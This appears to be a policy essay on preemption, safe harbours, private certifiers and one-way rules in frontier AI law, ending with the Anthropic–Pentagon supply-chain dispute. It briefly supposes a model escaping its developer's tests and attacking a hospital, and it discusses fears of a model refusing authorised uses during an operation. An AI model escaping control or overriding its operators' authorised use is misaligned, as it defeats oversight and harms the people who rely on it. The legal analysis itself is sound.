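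The airline said it had reserved the right to change the rules, and the Court let the state courts decide whether the contract allowed this. Similarly, if a contract lets an AI developer change its safety policy whenever it likes, preemption may not be the main obstacle to enforcing the developer's promise.

Northwest v. Ginsberg (2014) shows a limit on the protection for promises. Northwest removed a rabbi from its frequent-flyer programme, saying he had abused it by complaining too often. The programme's terms let the airline do this "in its sole judgment". He argued that the airline had broken the duty of good faith that Minnesota law implies in contracts. The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law blocked the claim. Minnesota didn't let parties contract out of that duty, so the duty came from the state rather than from the agreement. The Court suggested that the claim might survive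 in a state that let parties contract out.

Suppose federal law gave frontier developers 15 days to report a safety incident and barred states from setting a shorter deadline. If a developer promised a hospital group that it would report within 48 hours, the hospitals could probably enforce that promise under Cipollone and Wolens, even though no state could impose that deadline. European consumer law similarly stops France from requiring a 30-day return period but lets a French shop offer one.

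Suppose a state passed a law barring contracts from weakening a developer's earlier promise to report quickly. Under the same ceiling, the law would probably fail for the same reason the rabbi's claim did, because the parties couldn't opt out of it. So a ceiling might leave promises enforceable but prevent states from protecting them with a one-way rule. Congress would have to write that rule itself or let states do it.

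Congress can make a ceiling apply to contracts too. For much of the twentieth century, American telephone companies had to file their prices and terms with a federal agency and treat all customers alike. In AT&T v. Central Office Telephone (1998), a company that resold long-distance service said AT&T had promised it better service than the filed terms provided. The Supreme Court blocked the claim because enforcing side deals would have let AT&T favour some customers over others. It's hard to think of a similar reason to stop an AI developer from promising one customer more testing than another.

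The harder case for AI is a promise that appears only in a published safety framework. If federal law requires the developer to publish the framework, as section 4(a) of the FRONTIER Act would, it's less clear that the promise is voluntary. Lower courts once disagreed about a similar problem with pesticide labels, which the EPA has to approve. Glicksman and Levy cite a 1995 appeals court ruling that federal law blocked a claim for breach of an express warranty, and a 1994 ruling that allowed a claim based on an approved label. In Bates v. Dow Agrosciences (2005), the Supreme Court sided with farmers who said a weedkiller had damaged their peanuts, although its label said it was suitable wherever peanuts grow. Federal law required Dow to have a label, but didn't require it to make that promise.

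By that reasoning, a developer that had to publish a framework would still be responsible for any promise in it that the law didn't require. But someone would need the right to sue, and a member of the public who has read a framework usually has no contract with the developer. Section 4(a) partly solves this by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks, a requirement the federal government and participating states could enforce with fines. A customer could also have the framework written into its contract.

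## The case for safe harbours

Developers that can't get a single national standard may ask instead for a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from some lawsuits or penalties if they follow an approved code or pass a private certifier's audit.

Supporters argue that private bodies can learn faster than legislatures. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress may underfund them even when both parties support their work. He cites the outdated computer systems at the agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips. He expects private certifiers to use AI, for instance to write new tests or monitor developers automatically. Several certifiers could try different methods, and developers could leave one whose rules were needlessly expensive.

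Private bodies aren't always quick, though. Europe's standards organisations missed an April 2025 deadline for technical standards that the EU's AI Act relies on. BSA, a software industry group, has also warned that official approval of certifiers could favour particular tests too early.

Legal protection also gives firms a reason to join. American tort law lets people sue those whose carelessness injures them, so a developer might already be liable if it failed to take reasonable care and a criminal used its model to hurt someone. Courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Ball worries that judges and juries with no expertise will decide this in whichever cases happen to reach them, and that victims will sue the richest company involved rather than the one most at fault. If developers could earn protection by meeting a published standard, they would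 know in advance what they had to do.

Ball also compares AI to electricity and telephones. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer shouldn't have to answer for everything people do with its models either. But a phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an ordinary one, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and look for customers who keep making them. Ball himself lists this kind of monitoring among useful safeguards.

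### How Ball's proposal would work

A legislature would create a commission to license private certifiers. Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards and audit the developers that chose it once a year. A developer that passed would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (much more careless than ordinary negligence).

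Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. Normally the hospital would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under Ball's proposal, the hospital would probably lose if it could show only that a careful competitor would have tested its filters more thoroughly. It could still sue if the model had escaped from the developer's tests and attacked the hospital by itself, because the proposal grants immunity only for misuse by others. Civil rights and consumer protection statutes would still apply.

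The certifier could withdraw immunity from a developer that broke its standards, and the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations. Every developer using that certifier would then lose immunity, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball included this penalty to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

Ball would also accept weaker protection. Full immunity might apply only to incidents causing less than, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. The same presumption could replace immunity for all claims, though he expects some developers would then not join.

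### What happened to SB 813

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes private certification of AI and sponsored a similar bill in California, SB 813. The bill became law in September 2026, but by then it had lost nearly all the legal protection it originally offered.

The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, went further than Ball's proposal. A certificate would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional, and it would have protected both the developer and companies that used the certified model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, called this "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue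 the company or the developer.

The staff also doubted that anyone would check the certifiers properly. The state's attorney general would have had to approve at least one certifier, couldn't have changed its plans, and would have relied on each applicant to audit its own independence. Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which the victim could overcome with evidence. The presumption may have added very little protection, since someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove carelessness anyway.

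Fathom still wanted some form of protection. In October one of its founders told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version of the bill would offer a different type. But the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists no protection among the January version's provisions. TechNet, a technology trade group that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that it lacked "clear incentives".

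By July the bill had two levels of standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). One would have tested whether an AI system met the minimum requirements of state law, and the other whether it went substantially beyond them. The second could have given developers public credit for exceeding the minimum, but the final law includes neither standard.

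The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set requirements for certifiers by January 2028 but doesn't require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that a developer passed an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Consumer lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence, so the law may change little. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

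Other states have moved cautiously too. Virginia ordered a study of private certification in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme soon afterwards.

### Five strengths of protection

Safe harbours range from immunity to a slight advantage in court:

| Protection | What it does for a firm that follows the code | Example |
|---|---|---|
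| Immunity | Defeats the claim unless a narrow exception applies | Ball's proposal |
| Affirmative defence | Defeats the claim if the firm proves that it followed the code | Ohio's data protection law |
| Presumption of compliance | Treats the firm as complying unless someone proves otherwise | EU harmonised standards |
| Reduced penalties | Leaves the firm liable but may lower its fine | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
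| Evidence only | Lets the court give the audit whatever weight it deserves | SB 813 as signed |

The name of a legal protection doesn't always show how strong it is. SB 813's original protection was technically an affirmative defence, but a developer only had to produce a certificate, so it worked much like immunity.

*Chapter 1354* of the Ohio Revised Code gives a business a defence against tort claims that its poor security led to a data breach. The business must show that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. *Section 1354.03* lists the frameworks, including several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, the law firm Vorys notes that many of the frameworks have no standard certification process, so a business may find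 it difficult to prove that it conformed. A customer whose data leaked can therefore still try to show that the business did not follow its written programme.

The Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of uses, such as deliberately encouraging self-harm, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and also substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following a framework isn't enough by itself, so the defence is narrower than some summaries suggest. The defence gives companies more reason to look for problems than blanket immunity would.

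The EU's AI Act uses two of the weaker forms. A developer that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Until such standards exist for general-purpose models, developers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show compliance some other way. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act's rules on these models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must consider the company's commitments under the code when it sets the fine.

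The Act lets developers evaluate their own models, but the code, as CSIS explains, requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer can't find qualified experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the code, insisted that they shouldn't "grade their own homework".

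OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code anyway, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. This suggests that a safe harbour doesn't need to offer immunity if the law behind it already imposes duties. Signing the code is a convenient way for developers to meet obligations they would have in any case. Ball has to offer much more because his proposal includes no such duties.

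### Does the code become the most anyone does?

The main objection is that developers will do only what the code requires. The Judiciary Committee's staff described SB 813 as "setting a ceiling" for this reason. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks, and a company using its model might prefer not to know about them. Certifiers would also compete for customers, and might attract developers most easily by requiring less of them.

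The staff offered no data for this, but two older programmes provide some.

#### Children's privacy online

Under a 1998 federal law, American websites and apps need a parent's consent before they collect personal data from young children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can approve private programmes to check that companies comply. A company that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule under that law. Those guidelines must protect children at least as well as the rule does, so on paper the programmes can't weaken those protections.

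In practice, some safe-harbour programmes did little checking. TRUSTe ran one and also sold general privacy seals. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised for its seals, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. In 2017 it settled with New York's attorney general, who said it had failed to check popular children's websites properly for illegal tracking. In 2021, twenty years after approving the first programme, the FTC removed one from its approved list for the first time. It had warned Aristotle, which ran the programme, that it might not be monitoring members closely enough.

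For the 2018 study *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 popular free children's apps automatically and recorded what data each one sent and to whom. Most appeared to break the law, and those certified by an approved programme didn't seem to do much better than the rest.

Evidence also suggests that lenient certifiers attract untrustworthy customers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites' privacy seals with independent ratings of their safety. Sites with TRUSTe's general seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements gave visitors some useful information. Edelman studied general privacy seals, not the children's programmes, but his results suggest that competition between certifiers doesn't automatically reward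 the careful ones.

#### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care code in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association required every member to commit to the code, which covered pollution, accidents and the handling of chemicals. The code didn't require outside audits in its early years, and members that ignored it faced no real penalty.

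In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They used federal data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, and adjusted for each plant's size, its type of business and how harmful each chemical was. Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

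Firms chose whether to join, so something other than the code may explain the difference. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study and found an even worse result. Members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. But in a second study the same year, they found that the programme reduced accidents.

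One plausible explanation is that an accident injures a company's own workers and can close its plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a voluntary code for AI would probably work better against the theft of model weights, which developers already want to prevent, than against misuse that hurts strangers.

Responsible Care offered no legal protection and had no government oversight, so it is better evidence about weak industry codes than about Ball's proposal. The children's privacy programmes are a closer match because a regulator approved them and could remove them, but they still had serious problems.

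### Can governments check the checkers?

Ball would reply that his commission would audit certifiers before renewing their licences. He also suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked for developers off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. The FTC has also strengthened its oversight of the children's programmes. Rules it published in 2025 require them to publish lists of their members and give the FTC more information about how they discipline members.

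The best evidence that better auditing can work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories choose and pay the private auditors who measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and three co-authors ran there with 473 plants. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

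Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

SB 813 adopts only a little of this. A developer can pay its certifier market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer can still choose a different certifier next year, so a certifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A state agency that assigned certifiers and paid them from a fee on all developers would remove much of that pressure, but it would also end most of the competition that Ball hopes will produce better methods. For large risks this tradeoff seems reasonable, particularly since certifiers could still compete to get onto the agency's list.

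Ball's collective penalty might help too, but the commission may be reluctant to use it. If three of the five largest developers used the same certifier, revoking that certifier's licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. A smaller penalty, such as a fine on the certifier, would be easier to impose.

Governments can also make audits compulsory, so that they don't need to offer developers protection from lawsuits as a reward for agreeing to them. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first federal draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have gone further by having the government license and oversee the auditors, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

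### When a safe harbour lowers the floor

A safe harbour is compatible with a floor if the code requires at least as much as the statute and the firm must still obey the statute. Suppose a law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. If a code requires a report within 5 days, and developers who follow it get a smaller fine for breaking some other rule, the 15-day limit still applies in full. But if the code allows 30 days and the law treats anyone who follows the code as complying, the deadline is effectively 30 days.

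California's SB 53 has a safe harbour of the first kind. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules on incident reporting that a developer can follow instead of the state's (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The federal rules must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer has to tell the office that it intends to use them, and if it then breaks the federal rules, it also breaks state law. This saves the developer from duplicate reporting without giving it a substantially easier standard. "Substantially equivalent" leaves room for a slightly weaker rule, which a stricter law could have prevented by requiring protection at least as strong on every point.

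A code that goes beyond every statute but protects firms from tort claims is harder to judge. Ball wants certified developers to meet a higher standard of care than the law now demands. But the public would lose the right to sue over ordinary carelessness, and that right is also a kind of legal minimum. If the certifier missed a problem that a careful developer would have caught, the victims would bear the losses.

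Ball thinks they would be giving up less than it seems. Most tort cases are dismissed or settled, and only about half of what defendants pay reaches the victims. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for a catastrophe, because a developer can't pay more than it has. These are good reasons not to rely on lawsuits alone, but they don't justify giving developers immunity in return for an audit that the law could simply require.

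A safe harbour can also fall below the floor over time if a legislature raises the floor but the approved code stays the same. Developers could then keep their protection while following an outdated standard. Ohio gives businesses a year to adapt when a security framework changes, but frontier developers may release several new models in that time. An AI law could instead end the protection on the day a stricter duty takes effect, unless the code already meets it.

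## One-way rules already found in AI law and AI contracts

Labour and consumer law void contract terms mainly to protect someone who signed the contract, whereas frontier safety rules mostly protect people who have not signed any contract.

A non-derogation clause is less necessary here than in labour law, because a frontier developer owes its main safety duties to the state, and a contract with another company can't release it from them. Under a rule in California's Civil Code since 1872, people can waive a law made solely for their own benefit, but a private agreement can't override a law made for a public reason. If a bank and a developer agreed that the developer needn't report safety incidents, California's attorney general could still sue the developer for failing to report them.

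Private agreements can still weaken protection in less direct ways. A contract can stop an employee from talking to a regulator, or make a customer pay the developer's fines. A large customer can demand looser limits than the developer wants, provided the law doesn't require the stricter ones. If the law makes developers keep their own promises, they can rewrite those promises. The laws passed so far deal fairly well with secrecy clauses but much less well with the other problems.

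### Contracts that silence staff

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after the report. Former staff may be the only people outside a developer who know that it skipped a test, so agreements like these can keep the regulator from learning that the developer broke a safety rule.

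The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract or policy that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

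The ban is stronger than a rule that voids the clause, because the developer breaks the law by entering into the contract. The Act also requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or with a written notice every year. Furth-Matzkin's experiments with leases suggest that these notices may do more good than the ban, since people often obey void clauses until someone tells them the law. An employee who sues can recover legal fees. If the employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

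The protection is narrow, though. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California's general whistleblower statute protects other employees who report violations, but it probably wouldn't protect a sales engineer who reports that a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent if the developer has broken no law. Outside testers aren't employees, so SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from requiring them by contract to keep their results secret. The Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million doesn't apply to secrecy clauses, which leaves much of the enforcement to employees.

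New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law forbids retaliation against workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The labour law covers former employees and many independent contractors, and the danger doesn't have to involve 50 people. In those respects New York protects more people than SB 53 does, although it doesn't expressly ban contracts that stop workers from reporting.

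Illinois's 2026 law includes whistleblower protection and confidential channels for reporting concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These protections start on January 1, 2027, a year before large developers must have a safety framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). During that year, staff in Illinois will have a protected way to raise concerns, but no state-required framework to measure their employer against.

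### Making someone else pay

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had the clearest non-derogation clause of any American proposal on frontier AI. The clause would have voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill, made that liability harder to enforce, or shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. If a developer and its affiliates had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, a court could have held them all responsible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. His veto message didn't criticise the non-derogation clause.

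The ban on shifting liability probably mattered more than the ban on waivers. Only public officials could have enforced most of SB 1047, and a customer can't waive the attorney general's claims but can agree to reimburse the developer. Suppose a developer pays a $1 million penalty for breaking its safety framework, and its contract with a software company makes that company cover any fines connected with the company's use of the model. The state still collects the penalty, but the software company bears it instead of the developer.

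SB 53 has no such clause. California's Civil Code partly fills the gap by voiding a promise to cover the cost of a future act if the person doing the act knows at the time that it is unlawful. A developer that deliberately skipped a required report therefore couldn't pass on the fine, though one that missed the deadline through carelessness perhaps could.

There is a reasonable argument for letting companies allocate some of these costs. A hospital that turns off a filter against the developer's advice is better placed than the developer to prevent the resulting harm, and a contract that makes the hospital pay gives it a reason to leave the filter on. The argument doesn't apply to duties that only the developer can perform, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident. A future law could ban reimbursement for those duties and still let companies divide other losses.

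### Promises a developer can rewrite

SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework binding, and the attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty if the developer breaks it. But the developer has to keep a promise only while it remains in the framework.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If it skips the test while that promise is in force, it breaks the law. But it might delete the promise on June 1, release an untested model on June 10, and publish the new framework with its reasons on June 30. It could then argue that it had complied throughout. The attorney general might reply that a developer must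 follow its published framework until it publishes another, and the law's text is unclear on this point.

The public would have some information before June 30. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how involved outside evaluators were. A careful reader would notice on June 10 that no outside evaluators had taken part.

California's SB 53 sets no standard for the justification a developer must give when it changes its safety framework. The developer can't make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but it could drop a test and truthfully explain that its competitors don't run it. Unlike a factory seeking a weaker water permit, the developer only has to explain the change, so SB 53 has a disclosure rule rather than an anti-backsliding rule.

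The argument for this approach is that safety testing is changing quickly, so a developer that finds a better test should be able to switch without waiting for official approval. Published reasons also give employees, investors and journalists something to check. Several developers have revised their frameworks, and how they have used this freedom is a separate question.

Developers can probably weaken their frameworks in New York and Illinois too, since DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes no major difference between the three laws except Illinois's audits. Illinois also has higher penalties, up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state's yearly independent audit should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. But Levi and colleagues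 describe the audit as a check on compliance, so an auditor will presumably compare the developer's conduct with the framework then in force, which wouldn't catch a developer that had already deleted a promise from it.

#### A contract that overrides the statute

One clause of SB 53 is close to the opposite of a non-derogation rule. The Act doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government body and a frontier developer. If a military contract forbade the developer from telling anyone outside the federal government about an incident involving a classified model, California's 15-day reporting duty would not apply.

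California probably had little choice, because a state's power to interfere with federal contracts is limited. The word "strictly" suggests that the clause applies only when the developer can't obey both the contract and the Act. A contract that required less testing than the developer's framework wouldn't qualify, since the developer could still do the extra testing. Even so, two parties can write terms that displace a safety duty owed to the public, which is what labour law tries hardest to prevent.

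SB 53 also sets a ceiling within California. Cities and counties can't enforce their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if they adopted those rules in 2025 or later. So San Francisco, where several of the developers have their headquarters, can't impose stricter rules than the state's.

### Better terms for workers

The EU's AI Act has an explicit one-way rule, but only for workers. According to its preamble, member states can't add their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act allows them to. One exception is Article 2(11), which lets the EU and its member states keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers when employers use AI. They can also encourage or allow collective agreements that are more favourable to workers.

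A member state could therefore require an independent expert's opinion before an employer used AI to sort job applications. It couldn't use Article 2(11) to make the developer of the underlying model test it more thoroughly, because the article covers only rules about how employers use AI. For frontier safety, the article is more useful as a drafting model than as protection, because it shows that a legislature can set one standard for a whole market and still make it only a minimum for a particular group.

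Article 2(11) also doesn't require an employer to agree to anything. Under the Act, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. A union could bargain for a right to refuse the system, but the employer could say no. Some agreements already go well beyond a duty to inform. Spain's 2021 collective agreement for banks, for example, gave employees a right, with exceptions set by law, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables.

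#### What American unions have won

The United States has no equivalent of Article 2(11), but it hardly needs one while federal law leaves the subject open. American unions have negotiated limits on AI with employers, most famously in Hollywood.

The Writers Guild's 2023 contract with the studios limits their use of AI without banning it. A studio can't require a writer to use generative AI, or treat AI-generated text as source material in ways that would reduce the writer's pay or credit. It must also tell a writer if material it hands over came from AI. A writer can negotiate stronger protections, such as a promise not to train models on a script, but can't waive these minimums. The Supreme Court held in J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB (1944) that an individual contract can't take away what a union contract provides.

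The actors' 2023 contract relies more on consent. A studio needs an actor's permission to make and use a digital replica, and must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. Critics within the union pointed out that an actor who refuses might not get the part. Britain's opt-out from the 48-hour week has the same weakness. The union's 2025 video game agreement gave performers stronger control by letting them suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

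The two 2023 contracts were due to expire in May and June 2026. American labour law would not have stopped the unions from accepting weaker AI terms in exchange for, say, better health insurance. A union contract sets minimum terms for the people working under it, but the union and the employers can agree to lower those minimums in the next contract.

Outside Hollywood, the Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with large Las Vegas casinos give workers $2,000 in severance pay for each year of service if technology, including AI, eliminates their jobs. Journalists at the news outlet Politico had a contract requiring 60 days' notice of certain AI tools and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico published live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and later launched a tool that let subscribers generate reports. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract.

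The Politico clause is unusual because it protected readers as well as staff. Inaccurate summaries hurt the public, but they also threatened the journalists' reputations, and the journalists' union had the money and the right to bring a case. Contracts on frontier AI safety rarely include an organisation with a similar stake and the same ability to enforce them.

### A customer that wanted looser limits

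In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested a private limit stricter than the law. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military work were already looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

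The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used its models, so it had to rely on the department to follow them.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought existing law hadn't anticipated how much AI would change surveillance capabilities.

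The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. The department objected to a supplier having a say in such decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond these usage limits.

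On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new wording. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, accusing the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

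#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and won in one. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down the first designation. The statute behind it covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system, and she held that Anthropic didn't meet that definition. Once the department had a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down, and the department tested every new model before using it. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, but she accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

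On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader 2018 statute, which the majority read to cover the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, might manipulate a product to deny its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version in training, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever.

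Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised, in a passage quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected the free speech claim, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

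Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute was aimed at deliberate subversion and deception and didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

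The disagreement is partly about facts. If a limit is only written down, the model will still do what the department asks, and Anthropic can at most complain or sue. If Anthropic also trains the limit into the next version, the model might refuse during an operation. Judge Lin thought the department's own testing dealt with that risk, but the appeals court thought the department was entitled to avoid it altogether.

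On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Ball and Fathom, who promoted private certification, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did TechNet, which had fought Fathom's bill in California.

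#### What would have protected the limit?

A non-derogation rule wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the department asked for exactly the level of protection the law required, like an employer who cuts pay to the legal minimum. SB 53 wouldn't have helped either, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

Congress could protect such a limit by enacting it. If a statute banned lethal autonomous weapons without human control, a contract for "all lawful uses" would include the ban automatically. A statute would also answer the department's best argument, that elected officials should decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026) makes a practical version of that argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. He accepts that a company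 may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses makes it too uncertain whether its product will work when needed.

That is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, and it could have. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The same reason is weaker support for excluding Anthropic's products from other contractors' work for the department, or for ordering unrelated agencies to stop using Claude.

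Another option is to protect developers that refuse to give up a limit, without writing the limit itself into law. European law gives similar protection to workers who won't opt out of the 48-hour week. Such a rule for AI would let a government agency buy from another developer, but not use its security powers against a developer because of terms it had stated openly. Judge Lin's ruling comes close to this, though it is based on free speech and the wording of one statute. Under the appeals court's ruling, a developer that insists on a stricter limit can lose much more than the contract. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business.

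## Does locking in commitments discourage firms from making them?

California's SB 53 lets a developer weaken its own safety framework if it publishes its reasons. A stricter law could forbid most weakening, as the Clean Water Act does for pollution permits. The main objection is that companies will promise less if they can never take a promise back, so the public might end up with weaker safeguards than before.

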